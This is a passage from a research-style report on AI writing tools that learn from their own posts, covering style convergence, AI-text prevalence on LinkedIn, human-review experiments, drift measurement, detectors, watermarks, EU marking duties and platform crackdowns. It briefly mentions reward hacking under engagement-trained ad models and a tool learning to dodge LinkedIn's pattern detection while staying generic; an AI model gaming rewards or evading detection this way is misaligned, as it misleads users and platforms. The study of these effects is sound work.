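The models also became more alike, but some of that may be a sign of success, since two models that have both learned to solve a maths problem should give similar answers. Book passages are closer to social media posts because they can continue in many acceptable ways. Most of the increase in similarity on these passages occurred even when the models exchanged nothing, presumably because both kept training on the same books.

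For writing tools, the benefit might be a format or a subject that a writer had never tried. This benefit depends on differences between accounts, so it shrinks as they become more alike. Vu and colleagues used no new human text after the first round. On the web, people continue to add their own posts, which should slow the convergence.

### How much of a feed is AI-written?

The best-known recent estimate comes from Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI-written text. *AI Content Is Everywhere on Social Media, Especially LinkedIn*, by Pangram's chief executive, Spero (2026), covers 1,002,627 posts and comments that users of the company's browser extension saw while scrolling and agreed to share. The detector classified more than 40% of LinkedIn posts over 250 words as fully AI-generated. 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests* gives the figure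 as 41%.

That figure applies only to long posts on one platform. The average for everything over 50 words across all five platforms in the sample was 13.8%. On Reddit, 98.1% of replies appeared to be human-written.

Spero puts the detector's false-positive rate (the share of human texts it classifies as AI-written) at about one in 10,000. An independent test by Jabarian and Imas (2025), *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, supports a very low rate. They collected 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020 and had four language models write matching versions. Pangram misclassified almost none of the medium and long passages, whether human or AI-written, and slightly more of the short ones. The passages included news, blogs and product reviews but no social media posts, which might be harder to classify. Even a false-positive rate of 1% would add less than one percentage point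 to the LinkedIn estimate.

The choice of users is a bigger source of uncertainty. Spero told 404 Media that the true share is probably higher, because people who install an AI detector are likely to block accounts that post AI-written text. But people might also install a detector because their feeds contain an unusual amount of AI-written text. The true share could also be higher because the detector may miss some AI text. The Decoder suggests that Pangram's detector is probably better at recognising human writing than AI writing.

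Data from GPTZero, a rival company, gives a similar result for LinkedIn. *Scrolling through ghosts* (Cui, 2026) reports that GPTZero's browser extension classified 42% of the LinkedIn posts it scanned from July to October 2026 as AI-written, compared with 25% on Facebook, 13% on X and about 5% on Reddit and YouTube. In the test by Jabarian and Imas, GPTZero was less accurate than Pangram and unsuitable for texts under 50 words, so its figures may be less reliable where posts are short. In a smaller study described by PPC Land, the detection company Originality.ai classified 53.7% of 3,368 long LinkedIn posts as likely AI, but the posts came from only 99 influential profiles.

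LinkedIn offered all its users the same AI tool for rewriting their posts. According to Fortune (2026), the company plans to replace it with one that only proofreads.

These surveys measure how much text AI wrote, not how similar the posts are. If 41% of long LinkedIn posts are AI-written, both posts in a randomly chosen pair are AI-written about one time in six. Those two posts might share an opening and a rhythm, or they might be very different. Finding out whether posts have become more alike would require comparing them with each other and with posts from before the tools became common.

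In records that track networks of AI agents over time, connected accounts on Chirper grew more alike, while Moltbook's forums showed no consistent trend.

### What convergence would cost

Some convergence is welcome. Readers benefit from clear structure and correct spelling, and a person writing in a second language may want to sound like everyone else. More is lost when the tool replaces something informative, such as a regional expression, a local example or an unpopular argument.

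Writers whose habits are far from the model's defaults could lose the most. With the same assumed pull as before, someone whose rate for a habit is 50 percentage points from the default moves a quarter of that distance, or 12.5 points, in the first turnover of the window, while someone four points away moves one point. If the default resembles mainstream American English, the pull will remove much of what distinguishes the writing of a minority-dialect speaker, while many American writers will hardly notice a change in their own.

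Which viewpoints become scarce depends on the model. Strongly partisan tweets became rarer in the training loops of Kovač and colleagues, while the models that Nudo and colleagues tested produced too few neutral replies. A widely used tool could therefore make either strongly partisan or neutral posts less common in a debate.

Convergence would also make public text less useful for training new models. In a large collection of text, a fairly common writing habit is unlikely to disappear by chance, but it can still disappear if thousands of tools all replace it with the same default. A company could then learn less from each post, even if it collected more posts every year.

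Researchers already have difficulty finding text they can trust was written by people. To find out how varied people's own answers are, Schaeffer and colleagues collected crowdsourced responses to three of the requests. They suspected that language models had written most of the responses, and left them out of the comparison.

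## Does a person's review keep the tool on course?

A person who reads every post before it goes out can fix or reject a draft that sounds wrong, which is the usual answer to worries about drift. Review catches some problems well, such as a wrong date or an embarrassing joke, because they stand out in a single draft. Drift is harder to catch because it only shows across many posts. In the earlier example, a writer's question openings fell from 50% to 40% of posts after one turnover of a 30-post window, a change from 15 posts to 12, and no single draft would have looked odd.

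Review corrects drift only if the writer notices the change, edits enough to reverse it, and keeps a sense of their own voice that doesn't shift with the drafts. Experiments bear on each condition, though mostly in single sessions and with tools that hadn't learned from the participants' posts.

### How much do people change?

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 UK adults to write paragraphs about political propositions. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a paragraph for each person, based on a rating of how far they agreed with the proposition, their bullet points or their finished paragraph. The researchers asked participants to edit the AI version until it reflected their opinion.

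Participants edited the AI version only 23% of the time, and most of the edits were minor. When asked which version they would rather use, they chose the AI version over their own in 63% of cases. In just over half of those cases, they said it reflected their opinion better.

Readers rated the writers as more extreme in their opinions (by 4.5 points out of 100) and more confident (by 7.8) when they read the AI versions, but also as friendlier and less angry. The readers didn't know how each paragraph had been written, and the comparison left out AI paragraphs that the writers had liked less than their own. The distortions were smaller, but still present, when the model had the writer's full paragraph to work from.

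Most writers had said they would not want AI to make their politics seem more extreme. To find out whether they hadn't noticed this happening, the team showed some of a new group of 669 writers a pop-up warning about such effects. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited or which version they preferred, so Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance is an unlikely explanation. But a general warning doesn't identify which sentence to change, and a shift of 4.5 points may be hard to see in one paragraph.

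People might edit more carefully when a post will appear under their own name. But these participants had only three paragraphs to check and were told directly to edit them. Someone approving a week of scheduled posts in one sitting may give each one less attention.

### What editing leaves behind

Baumler and colleagues studied more willing editors, who edited AI drafts to sound like themselves. The team excluded anyone who never edited a draft. The remaining 81 participants each chose six tasks, such as wedding vows or an apology. They wrote two texts alone and edited AI drafts for the other four, spending at least two minutes on each.

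The team measured style with embeddings, which are lists of numbers, designed here to be similar for texts by the same author. The table gives effect sizes as Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference in units of standard deviation.

| Comparison | Effect size | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Change in likeness to the person's unassisted writing after editing | +0.55 | 0.38 to 0.71 |
| Change in likeness to AI text after editing | −0.41 | −0.44 to −0.39 |
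| Edited text's likeness to the person's unassisted writing, compared with its likeness to AI text | −1.43 | −1.55 to −1.32 |
| How well participants felt the edited text represented their style, compared with their unassisted text | 0.01 | −0.17 to 0.19 |

On tasks where participants gave personal style the highest importance, editing raised the text's similarity to their own writing from about 0.51 to 0.56 and lowered its similarity to AI text from 0.73 to 0.69. This closed about 42% of the gap between the two scores. On tasks where style mattered less to them, similarity to AI text fell only about half as far. Many routine social media posts probably belong in that group.

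Participants didn't notice the remaining gap and felt the edited texts represented their style as well as the texts they had written alone. They had added many contractions and removed 23% of the em dashes, which are widely associated with AI. But they rarely removed less notorious words that were common in the drafts, such as "exploring" and "guiding". Because participants left similar features in place, their edited texts resembled other participants' edited texts more than their own unassisted writing (*g* = 1.14).

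The participants may have been right about what matters in their style. The embedding scores correlated only weakly with their own judgements (*r* = 0.24), and the team had just two unassisted texts per person for comparison, written for different tasks. Leftover features that neither the writer nor the readers notice may do no harm in a single post, but in a feedback loop the tool can copy them.

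### Do the writer's own views move?

A writer who checks the tool's drafts against their own opinions needs those opinions to stay reasonably independent of the tool. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, tested this with 1,506 US participants. Each wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote unassisted, while others saw suggestions from GPT-3, an OpenAI model that the team had set up to favour one side.

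Participants with a biased assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for the assistant's side in their sentences, a shift of about half a standard deviation. Convenience explains only part of this shift. People who spent four to six minutes on the post still shifted by about a third of a standard deviation, and only 11.5% of participants' sentences came entirely from the model.

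The participants' answers to a later survey also shifted, by about 0.2 standard deviations. Of those whose assistant favoured social media, 45% said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. Few noticed the bias, and even when the suggestions went against their own views, only 30% said they were unbalanced.

A follow-up with more than 2,500 participants covered subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who saw biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale. This included people who had accepted none of the suggestions. A disclaimer that the AI could make mistakes didn't prevent the shift.

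These experiments gave people a topic and a deliberately biased assistant, then measured their views in the same study. The effect may be much smaller in everyday use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), 3,160 people used a chatbot. For some of them, it quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, those people's views had moved by only 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 after a single openly persuasive conversation.

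The main obstacle was that 40% of the people assigned to the persuasive chatbot never had a conversation in which it mentioned basic income. A writing tool has more chances to influence its user, since it supplies wording whenever they post about a subject. In a side experiment closer to that situation, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either favoured it or gave a balanced account. The favourable version moved views by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. But a writing tool that imitates its user will often repeat opinions the user already holds, so it may entrench or sharpen those opinions more often than reverse them.

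### Repeated exposure to a biased machine

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) studied how a small bias can grow as it passes from people to a machine and back. Fifty people briefly saw groups of 12 faces and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their answers chose "sad" 65% of the time.

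New participants then judged 300 groups of faces, giving their own answer each time before seeing the classifier's. They chose "sad" 51% of the time in the first block and 61% in the last. Participants who saw other people's answers instead of the classifier's showed no such increase.

The classifier exaggerated most when the training answers were unreliable. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on random answers, 53% of which were "sad", it chose "sad" every time. A system that always gives the more likely answer can repeat one answer every time, even if only a slight majority of its training data favors it. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so they may exaggerate less, but they could still make a writer's mild habit more regular in the same way.

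In another task, participants estimated how many dots were moving to the right. An accurate algorithm made their own estimates more accurate, while a biased one made them more biased. The effects were equally large, but participants thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more. So repeated exposure to a good tool could improve a writer's judgement, but the writer might not notice a bad tool's influence.

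The experiment with faces didn't repeat the feedback loop, because the classifier never learned from the new participants' answers. Judging faces is also very different from judging one's own prose. Writers can compare a draft with habits they have formed over years, which should make their standards harder to shift.

Warnings may work better in tasks like these. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that warnings reduced how much of an AI's bias people acquired. In one of its experiments, some participants were told the AI's error rate. Writers rarely have a comparable figure, because nobody can measure how often a tool fails to sound like them.

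### Does personalisation help people stay in charge?

Personalised drafts might make review easier because writers would have less to correct, but they might also make writers less critical. Two studies from January 2026 support different conclusions.

Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026), in *Who Owns the Text?*, asked 176 people to write an email without AI, then a proposal and a cover letter, in varying order, with optional one-sentence suggestions from an AI. For half the participants, the AI first derived a short description of their style from a sample of their writing. The team measured ownership, the feeling that a text is one's own, on a seven-point scale.

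Ownership was 0.85 to 1.03 points lower for the texts written with AI. Because the email was also a different kind of text, some of that difference may not be due to AI. The effect of personalisation is clearer, since the team assigned it at random. It raised ownership by 0.43 points and the share of AI text in the final drafts by five percentage points, but had no significant effect on the number of edits.

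Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Personalization Paradox*, found the opposite effect on ownership with a different kind of personalisation. Their 46 participants read articles and then wrote an argumentative essay with AI suggestions. For one group, the AI used only passages the participant had highlighted, while for the other it used the full articles.

| Measure | Full articles | Personalised from highlights |
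|---|---|---|
| Average number of edits | 1,847 | 588 |
| Share of the essay that was unchanged AI text | 71% | 92% |
| Ownership (1 to 7) | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| Autonomy, or sense of control (1 to 7) | 5.4 | 4.4 |

Participants in the personalised group highlighted far more text, apparently to give the AI more material. Qin and colleagues therefore personalised the content of the suggestions, while Zhang and colleagues personalised their style. A tool that learns from past posts may do both, which could make a writer more comfortable with the wording while leaving them less involved in choosing what to say.

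In both studies, personalisation increased the proportion of AI text that people used. For a feedback loop, this matters more than whether they felt the text was their own. A tool that imitates its user well could increase the share of its own text in the posts it learns from faster than one that imitates them poorly, because the user would have fewer reasons to rewrite or reject its drafts.

Keeping an independent voice may also require practice. In *Borrowed or kept?*, which used a seven-point scale, people who had adopted AI text directly scored 0.49 points lower on a later unaided essay than on their first. People who had written their own text before using AI scored 0.17 points higher. The researchers caution that the first group had less practice before the later essay, which may explain the difference. The study measured reasoning, so it doesn't show that the first group lost their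 style.

Memory is another weak point. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) reports that people misremember what they created with AI and what they created without it. A writer who checks whether a draft sounds right by rereading their archive could mistake an old AI post for their own.

### What approval teaches the tool

A writer's edits can correct a feedback loop only if the tool learns from the edited version. If the tool stores its original drafts as samples, the published posts may improve while the next drafts repeat the same faults.

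The earlier equation for exaggeration can include editing. Suppose the writer edits a fraction *h* of the tool's drafts, and each edit removes a fraction *c* of the difference between the draft and the writer's original style. If the tool learns from the published version, the own-output share *a* in the equation becomes

*a* × (1 − *h* × *c*)

Editing therefore has the same effect as replacing a fraction *h* × *c* of the tool's posts with unaided ones. The table uses an exaggeration factor of 1.2, a writer who publishes nothing unaided, and edits that remove 42% of the difference, as in the study by Baumler and colleagues.

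| Share of drafts edited | Strength of the trait after 10 turns | Where it settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.2 times the original | Keeps growing |
| 23% | 3.7 times | Keeps growing |
| 50% | 2.3 times | 4.0 times |
| 100% | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |

At the 23% rate that Röttger and colleagues observed, editing slows the growth but doesn't stop it. The 42% figure is probably too high for those edits, since most of them were minor, and it describes overall style, so it may not apply to any single trait. The table also holds only if the writer always edits towards their original style. If their standard shifts with exposure, as the audience's preferences do in the model by Wei and colleagues, even regular editing will leave some of the drift in place.

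Edits also contain information that the final post lacks. If a writer deletes the closing question from five drafts in a row, a tool that compares each draft with its published version can learn to stop adding one. A tool that stores only the final posts has just five examples without a closing question, which, as with hashtags, may not be enough to override the model's default. Bolta and Social9 both advertise learning from edits but don't explain how it works.

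Approval without editing is much harder to interpret. The user may think the draft sounds exactly like them, think it is good enough, or have no time to change it. A tool that treats approved posts as samples of the user's voice records all three the same way. It labels its own text as the user's, including any features the user overlooked.

Learning from the writer's preferences wouldn't necessarily solve this. A tool trained on the choices people made in the study by Röttger and colleagues would learn to move away from its users' own writing. Some users might welcome that because they want to write better, but their approval wouldn't show that the tool had kept their original voice. When the researchers used reward models to reduce the distortions writers objected to, writers accepted the resulting text less often.

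### Occasional use and automatic publishing

How much review can achieve depends on how people use the tool. Someone who writes most of their posts and asks for help with a few keeps adding fresh samples of their own style, keeps practising, and can compare a draft with something they wrote that week. In the earlier example, the writer wrote two posts unaided for every five from the tool, and an exaggerated trait settled at twice its original strength. If the writer also edited 23% of the tool's drafts in the way assumed above, the trait would settle at about 1.6 times its original strength.

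Someone who reviews each post but approves nearly all of them unchanged can stop an unacceptable post, but their approval adds none of their own wording to the archive. The tool can learn from the drafts they reject if it records the rejections. Otherwise, they mainly influence the tool by choosing which posts to publish, and they can choose only from the kinds of post it already produces.

Automatic publishing removes even that check. Bolta says most teams eventually trust the tool enough to stop reviewing posts in some workflows. By then, the archive may already contain months of approved AI text, and the team's trust may rest on how rarely they felt a need to edit. Once review stops, there are no more edits or rejections, and the audience's reactions become the main new information about whether a post was good.

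## How can drift be detected and limited?

A writer who approves drafts one at a time can easily miss slow drift, but the tool's maker can measure it. To do this, the maker needs a record of how the writer wrote before using the tool and a copy of the tool that stays outside the feedback loop.

### A comparison test for one account

In the example of the writer with 200 posts, the tool's maker saves those posts before the tool drafts anything and never changes the saved set. The maker reserves 50 posts for measurement and gives the other 150 to two copies of the tool. The working copy learns as usual, including from posts it wrote. The comparison copy learns only from the 150 posts and whatever the writer later writes without the tool, and its drafts are never published.

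Each month, the maker gives both copies the same prompts, with the same base model and settings. Half the prompts could stay the same all year so that the months can be compared, and half could come from the writer's current subjects. The maker then measures how far each copy's drafts are from the 50 reserved posts.

Without the comparison copy, the maker might blame the loop for changes that would have happened anyway, since people's writing changes over time. In *SPRInG*, Kim and Kim (2026) divided the histories of 100 researchers and 100 Amazon reviewers into five consecutive periods. Depending on the measure, the researchers' abstracts changed 1.9 to 7.1 times as much between the first and last periods as random variation within each person's work would predict, and the reviews changed 2.2 to 4.3 times as much. The reviews come from a collection published in 2019, so today's writing tools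 can't have caused their drift.

The news also changes what people write about, and a new base model can suddenly change every customer's drafts. These changes affect both copies, so the difference between them mostly reflects the loop. Suppose the working copy's distance from the reserved posts rises from 0.20 to 0.31 in six months, while the comparison copy's rises from 0.20 to 0.26. The loop would then account for about 0.05 of the 0.11 increase.

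The test may underestimate the loop's effect. If the writer picks up habits from the tool, those habits will appear in the unaided posts, and the comparison copy will learn them too. A third copy that learned only from the original 150 posts would avoid this problem, but it would become outdated as the writer changed.

### What to measure

For style, Kim and Kim compared how often people used function words, such as "the", "but" and "of", which depend less on the subject than other words do. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

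JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P*, *M*) + ½ KL(*Q*, *M*)

*P* and *Q* are the word frequencies in two sets of posts, *M* is their average, and KL is the divergence that Meta penalised when training AdLlama. With base-2 logarithms, the result ranges from 0, when the frequencies are identical, to 1, when the two sets have no words in common.

One measure of topic spread is the effective number of topics, *e*^*H*, where *H* is the entropy of the topics' shares (using natural logarithms). Four equally common topics give a value of 4. If one topic takes 85% of the posts and the other three take 5% each, the value falls to 1.8, even though the writer still covers all four.

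To detect factual errors, the maker can count claims that the source material doesn't support, but it should also check for omissions. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly retrained a model on its own reports about chest X-rays. The rate of invented findings stayed at around 20%, but the share of reports that contained "no acute findings" when the X-ray showed a critical abnormality rose from 13% to 40% in four generations.

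Detecting a change in hostility takes many drafts, because hostile posts are uncommon in most accounts. If the comparison copy writes hostile drafts 5% of the time and the working copy 10%, the maker needs about 430 drafts from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Generating that many takes little compute, but a classifier would have to score them, and people should check a sample of its labels.

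Simple measures can improve while the writing gets worse. When He and colleagues trained a model on synthetic clinical notes, the ratio of different words to total words rose from 0.042 in the authentic notes to 0.070 in the first synthetic generation, while the number of different medical terms fell from 656 to 464. A maker could guard against this by listing specific habits and subjects from the writer's early posts and counting how many still appear in later ones.

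A fall in variety can also give early warning. In *Silent Collapse*, Zhang (2026) repeatedly trained small language models on their own text and measured the entropy of their predictions on a fixed set of texts. In five runs on children's stories, entropy fell below half its starting value at a median of round four, two rounds before the models visibly failed.

The warning isn't always right. When Zhang repeated the experiment with GPT-2 and mixed in 10% real text, entropy fell below half by round two, but the loop recovered. After ten rounds, the model's perplexity on real text was 29.7, slightly better than the 30.9 it started with. Without real text, perplexity reached 208.

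Zhang's results also suggest that drift should be corrected early. In one run, after a brief correction with 0.5% real text, the model from round eight had a perplexity of 124, compared with 57 for the model from round four. A longer correction with 10% real text brought both below 39. A tool with frozen weights should be easier to correct.

### Changing what the tool learns from

The most direct safeguard is to label posts the tool wrote and exclude them from the samples it learns from. A program that both drafts and publishes can add the label when it writes a post, with almost no extra work. Excluding every labelled post reduces the share of the tool's own output in the samples to zero, apart from text the user drafted elsewhere.

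Someone who no longer writes unaided gives the tool nothing new to learn from. In the study by Kim and Kim, the average meaning of the researchers' abstracts moved by 0.10 between the first and second periods, and by 0.28 between the first and fifth. A tool that learned only from the first period would therefore become increasingly outdated. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) shows theoretically that retraining can't improve a model's performance without a continuing supply of real data.

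A maker could instead choose which new posts to learn from. Kim and Kim's system gives each new text a score:

score = (log *p*_base − log *p*_adapted) + *α* × log *p*_base

Here *p*_adapted is the probability of the text under the model already adapted to the user, and *p*_base is its probability under the general model. The part in brackets favours text the adapted model hasn't yet learned to predict. The last part filters out gibberish. Learning only from high-scoring texts gave results 8% better than learning from all of them.

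Kim and Kim tested this on real people's histories, without a feedback loop. The two parts of the score would probably conflict on a post written by the tool. The adapted model would already assign its own post a high probability, which lowers the score, but the general model might rate the post as fluent, which raises it. A maker would need to test which effect is stronger before using the method to filter out the tool's own text.

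**Giving edited posts more weight** makes the tool learn more from people's corrections. Suppose a window holds 24 posts that the writer approved unchanged and six that they edited. If each edited post counts four times, edited posts make up half of what the tool learns from. Under the earlier assumptions (20% exaggeration per turn and edits that remove 42% of the difference), a trait that would otherwise grow without limit settles at four times its original strength.

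A tool's maker that has both the draft and the published version can compare them. Without the draft, it could use a detector like the one in *MixDetect* (2026), which estimates word by word how much AI editing a text contains. The detector's score tends to fall when a person edits AI text, and it can distinguish AI editing from human revision. But edits aren't always about style. A writer may edit most on subjects the tool handles badly, and giving heavily edited posts extra weight would then make those subjects more common in the samples.

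**Keeping a fixed share of human-written examples** has the best experimental support, including from Wei and colleagues, who also prove a theorem giving conditions for a single stable outcome. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) also finds that repeated training stays within a bounded region once the ratio of human to synthetic data passes a threshold. In Zhang's experiments, a fixed limit on how much the model learned from its own text worked slightly better than a more complicated scheme that adjusted the amount when warning signs appeared, with perplexities of 10.9 and 11.9 at the same average exposure to generated text. However, Zhang chose the limit after seeing the adaptive scheme's average, and a maker wouldn't know the right level in advance.

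The right share of human-written posts depends on what the maker wants to prevent. In the earlier calculation of exaggeration, a fifth was enough to stop a trait from growing forever, but half was needed to keep the trait close to its original strength. The drawback is again that the human-written posts get old and leave less room for recent posts.

He and colleagues compared this measure with two others on X-ray reports. Larger shares of real text (25%, 50% or 75%) preserved more of the model's vocabulary. Generating more synthetic text didn't solve the problem. When the team increased it from 10,000 to 25,000 reports, average perplexity was 347, compared with 212 when the volume stayed fixed. Filtering the synthetic reports for quality helped when a quarter of the data was real, leaving a vocabulary of 93 words instead of 43. But the model in the unmixed test began with 3,611 words, so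 filtering may improve a mixture with little real text without making it adequate.

**Retrieving for variety** would stop a prompt from filling up with near-copies of the latest posts. A standard method picks the samples one at a time, each time taking the post with the highest value of

*λ* × (similarity to the request) − (1 − *λ*) × (highest similarity to any post already picked)

When *λ* is 1, this is ordinary retrieval by topic. Lower values favour posts unlike those already in the prompt, but make the selection less relevant. This matters because close matches made better samples than random posts in the tests by Patel and colleagues.

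The evidence for variety is indirect, because it comes from studies that did not test the formula above in a writing loop. Wei and colleagues protected rare image classes by choosing reference data from those classes. Kim and Kim kept a small store of texts that the adapted model still predicted poorly, and adding retrieval from that store improved results by up to 23% over the adapted model alone. Variety also achieves little if all the posts are tool-written, so a maker would need to combine it with labels.

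### Changing what the tool aims for

Training on likes or clicks can include a penalty for moving away from a reference model, as AdLlama's training did. For a personal tool, a penalty for moving away from the general base model would preserve that model's default style, which the writer may want to avoid. A better reference would be a model fine-tuned on the writer's saved posts and then frozen, so that it doesn't drift with the tool.

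AdLlama's penalty didn't rule out reward hacking, and a stronger one would give up some of the response the maker hoped to gain.

A tool could learn from ratings that people give on reflection instead of from their immediate reactions. A month after publication, its maker could show the writer five random posts and ask which they would gladly publish again, and readers could answer a similar question. The audit of Twitter by Milli and colleagues suggests that such ratings would reduce anger, though the tweets readers said they wanted were still about as hostile to the other side. Writers' ratings have a similar weakness, because people in a study by Röttger and colleagues often preferred AI text that distorted their opinions. Asking also takes people's time, so a maker will have far fewer ratings than likes.

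Factual checks matter more when a tool learns from its own posts, because an invented detail in one post can carry over into later ones. If a tool writes that its user ran a marathon in 2019, a later draft may treat the race as fact. Instructions to stay truthful didn't prevent such errors in El and Zou's experiments, so a separate step should compare each claim with a source.

Even a fairly good check gives the writer false warnings to review. Suppose five posts in every 100 contain an invented number, and the check catches 80% of those but also flags 5% of the sound posts. It would flag four bad posts and about five sound ones, so more than half of its warnings would be false, and the writer might start to ignore them. The tool's maker should keep posts with unresolved warnings out of the archive, whether or not the writer publishes them.

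Limiting how much the tool learns from engagement slows the selection of popular kinds of posts. In the earlier example, provocative posts grew from 10% of the material to half in about 12 rounds. If the tool chose only a quarter of its samples by popularity and the rest at random, the same growth would take about 45 rounds. The random samples would still include posts the tool wrote, so the limit delays the change but doesn't prevent it.

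Limiting drift also reduces engagement somewhat. In Han and colleagues' 2025 test of the Meta AI chatbot, the version with the smaller weight on predicted hearts avoided most of the helpfulness loss seen in the version with the larger weight, but its gain in hearts was only about a third as large.

### Detecting AI text after the fact

Labels don't cover posts that a user drafted in another program, and a new tool may start with an archive that has no labels. The maker would then need a detector for generated text.

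AI editing makes detection harder. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) tests a detector on 936 human drafts, three AI-edited versions of each, and 936 texts written entirely by AI. The table gives the AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a random AI text as more likely to be AI than a random human draft (guessing would score 50%). It also gives the share of AI texts caught when the detector wrongly flags 5% of human drafts.

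| Human drafts compared with the AI texts | AUROC | AI texts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 93.5% | 79% |
| 20–40% edited by AI | 88.1% | 69% |
| 40–60% edited by AI | 82.3% | 58% |
| 60–80% edited by AI | 77.7% | 52% |

Suppose an archive contains 200 tool-written posts and 200 posts that the writer drafted. If AI had not edited the writer's drafts, removing everything this detector flags would cut the tool-written share from 50% to about 18%. If AI had edited 60–80% of each draft, the share would fall only to about 33%. Either way, this would also remove ten of the writer's own posts.

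In *LLMTrace* (2025), detection worked well when a model had continued a text or filled gaps in it, but accuracy dropped sharply on manually edited text. Posts that a writer has edited are therefore among the hardest to classify.

*SnapJudge* (2026), which covers scientific writing, sets its detectors to flag only one human passage in 1,000. They still caught more than 88% of AI-written prose passages under 100 words, while Pangram 4's results depended much more on length. Light editing was a bigger problem than short length. None of six detectors flagged more than 13% of human texts with minor AI polishing, while the highest rate for major polishing was 65%. Whether a maker should exclude a lightly polished post is debatable, since a person wrote most of it.

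Some detectors are too unreliable to use. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tested detectors on academic writing by non-native speakers of English and reports that several simple statistical ones wrongly flagged more than 99% of the texts. A tool that used one of these to clean an archive could delete nearly everything a second-language writer had written and keep learning from what remained.

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words, so detecting it doesn't depend on guessing from style. In one common design, a secret rule splits the vocabulary in half at each step, and the model chooses words from one half slightly more often. Ordinary text uses that half about 50% of the time. If watermarked text uses it 65% of the time, a text of *n* tokens exceeds the expected count by about 0.3√*n* standard deviations.

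For 200 tokens, that is 4.2 standard deviations, a score ordinary text would reach less than once in 50,000 cases. For a 40-token post, it is only 1.9, which about 3% of ordinary posts would reach. If the writer replaced half the words in the longer text, its score would fall to about 2.1. Such a watermark could therefore identify long, unedited posts much more reliably than short or rewritten ones. The tool's maker would also need access to the secret rule, which may belong to another company.

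### Do the EU's marking duties apply?

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text to mark the output in a machine-readable form. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, but the transparency duties still applied from 2 August, according to the law firm Cobalt. Another firm, Lewis Silkin (2026), says that systems already on the market before that date had until 2 December to comply with the marking duty.

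The Act exempts systems that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user supplied, so a proofreading tool may not need a mark. For other systems, the European Commission has published a Code of Practice with practical steps, which Addleshaw Goddard (2026) describes as voluntary.

People and companies that publish AI text to inform the public on matters of public interest have a separate duty to disclose that AI generated it. Usercentrics, a company that sells compliance software, notes an exemption for content that a person has reviewed before publication. For this exemption, the Act also requires someone to hold editorial responsibility. An account that publishes automatically would have more difficulty meeting these conditions than one whose owner reads each post. Net Influencer points out that it is unclear who has these duties when an individual creator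 uses another company's tool.

These rules could help limit drift if tools read the marks and exclude marked posts from their samples, but the marking duty doesn't require tools to do this. A mark stored in a file's metadata could also disappear when someone copies the text into a social media post.

### What platforms did in 2026

Platforms restricted AI content while continuing to offer AI tools. *Can the apps stop AI slop?* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that by August 2026 Pinterest let users limit AI content in their feeds, YouTube had restricted payments for AI copies of other creators' work, and TikTok had expanded its labelling. Snapchat stopped recommending fully AI-generated videos in its Spotlight feed, but videos edited with its own AI tools still qualified, according to *Seven platforms just agreed on one rule* (Gupta, 2026). Meta launched Muse for creators in September 2026.

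LinkedIn has published the most figures. Its system detects generic AI posts and stops recommending them, though the author's connections can still see them. The Next Web reports that in early tests the system correctly flagged generic content 94% of the time, but LinkedIn gave no false positive rate, which strongly affects how many of the flags are mistakes. If 40% of posts are generic, wrongly flagging 1% of the others would make fewer than 2% of all flags mistakes, while wrongly flagging 10% would raise that share to about 14%.

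On 30 July, LinkedIn added a button for reporting posts that seem like "AI slop", and users clicked it more than a million times in two weeks. *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn's 'seems like AI slop' button* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that views of posts that LinkedIn classed as slop fell by 40% compared with a few weeks earlier. In November, LinkedIn began ranking suspected AI comments lower. *LinkedIn cracks down on AI-generated comments* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that views of such comments fell by more than 20% during testing.

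LinkedIn both defined the category and measured the result, so outsiders can't tell how many posts it missed. Its figures also show how often people saw these posts, rather than how many were published. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Writes Almost Half of LinkedIn Posts Despite Slop Crackdown* (2026) reports GPTZero data showing that the AI-written share of LinkedIn posts rose from about 30% in March to 42% in July. According to Cui, the share was also 42% for July to October as a whole. LinkedIn's measures may therefore have reduced how often people saw AI posts without reducing how many were published.

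In *More than 40% of LinkedIn posts flagged as AI-generated*, Hutchinson (2026) reports that GPTZero flagged 10% of posts across three platforms early in the year, then 19% across five platforms in July and 18–19% across the same number after platforms acted. Some of the rise may come from the change in coverage. Without a comparison group, we also can't tell whether the share would have levelled off anyway.

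Estimates differ between detectors too. AdNews' *More than four in five LinkedIn posts now likely AI-generated* (2026) reports that Originality.ai classified 81% of 5,000 LinkedIn posts from July as likely AI, almost twice GPTZero's figure for that month. Originality.ai sampled only posts of at least 100 words on nine topics, which may explain part of the gap.

If a tool learns from popular posts, demotion can keep AI-written posts out of its samples by reducing their likes. But LinkedIn's system also targets recognisable patterns, such as "it's not X, it's Y". The tool could learn from the lost likes to drop those phrases and still write posts that are just as generic.

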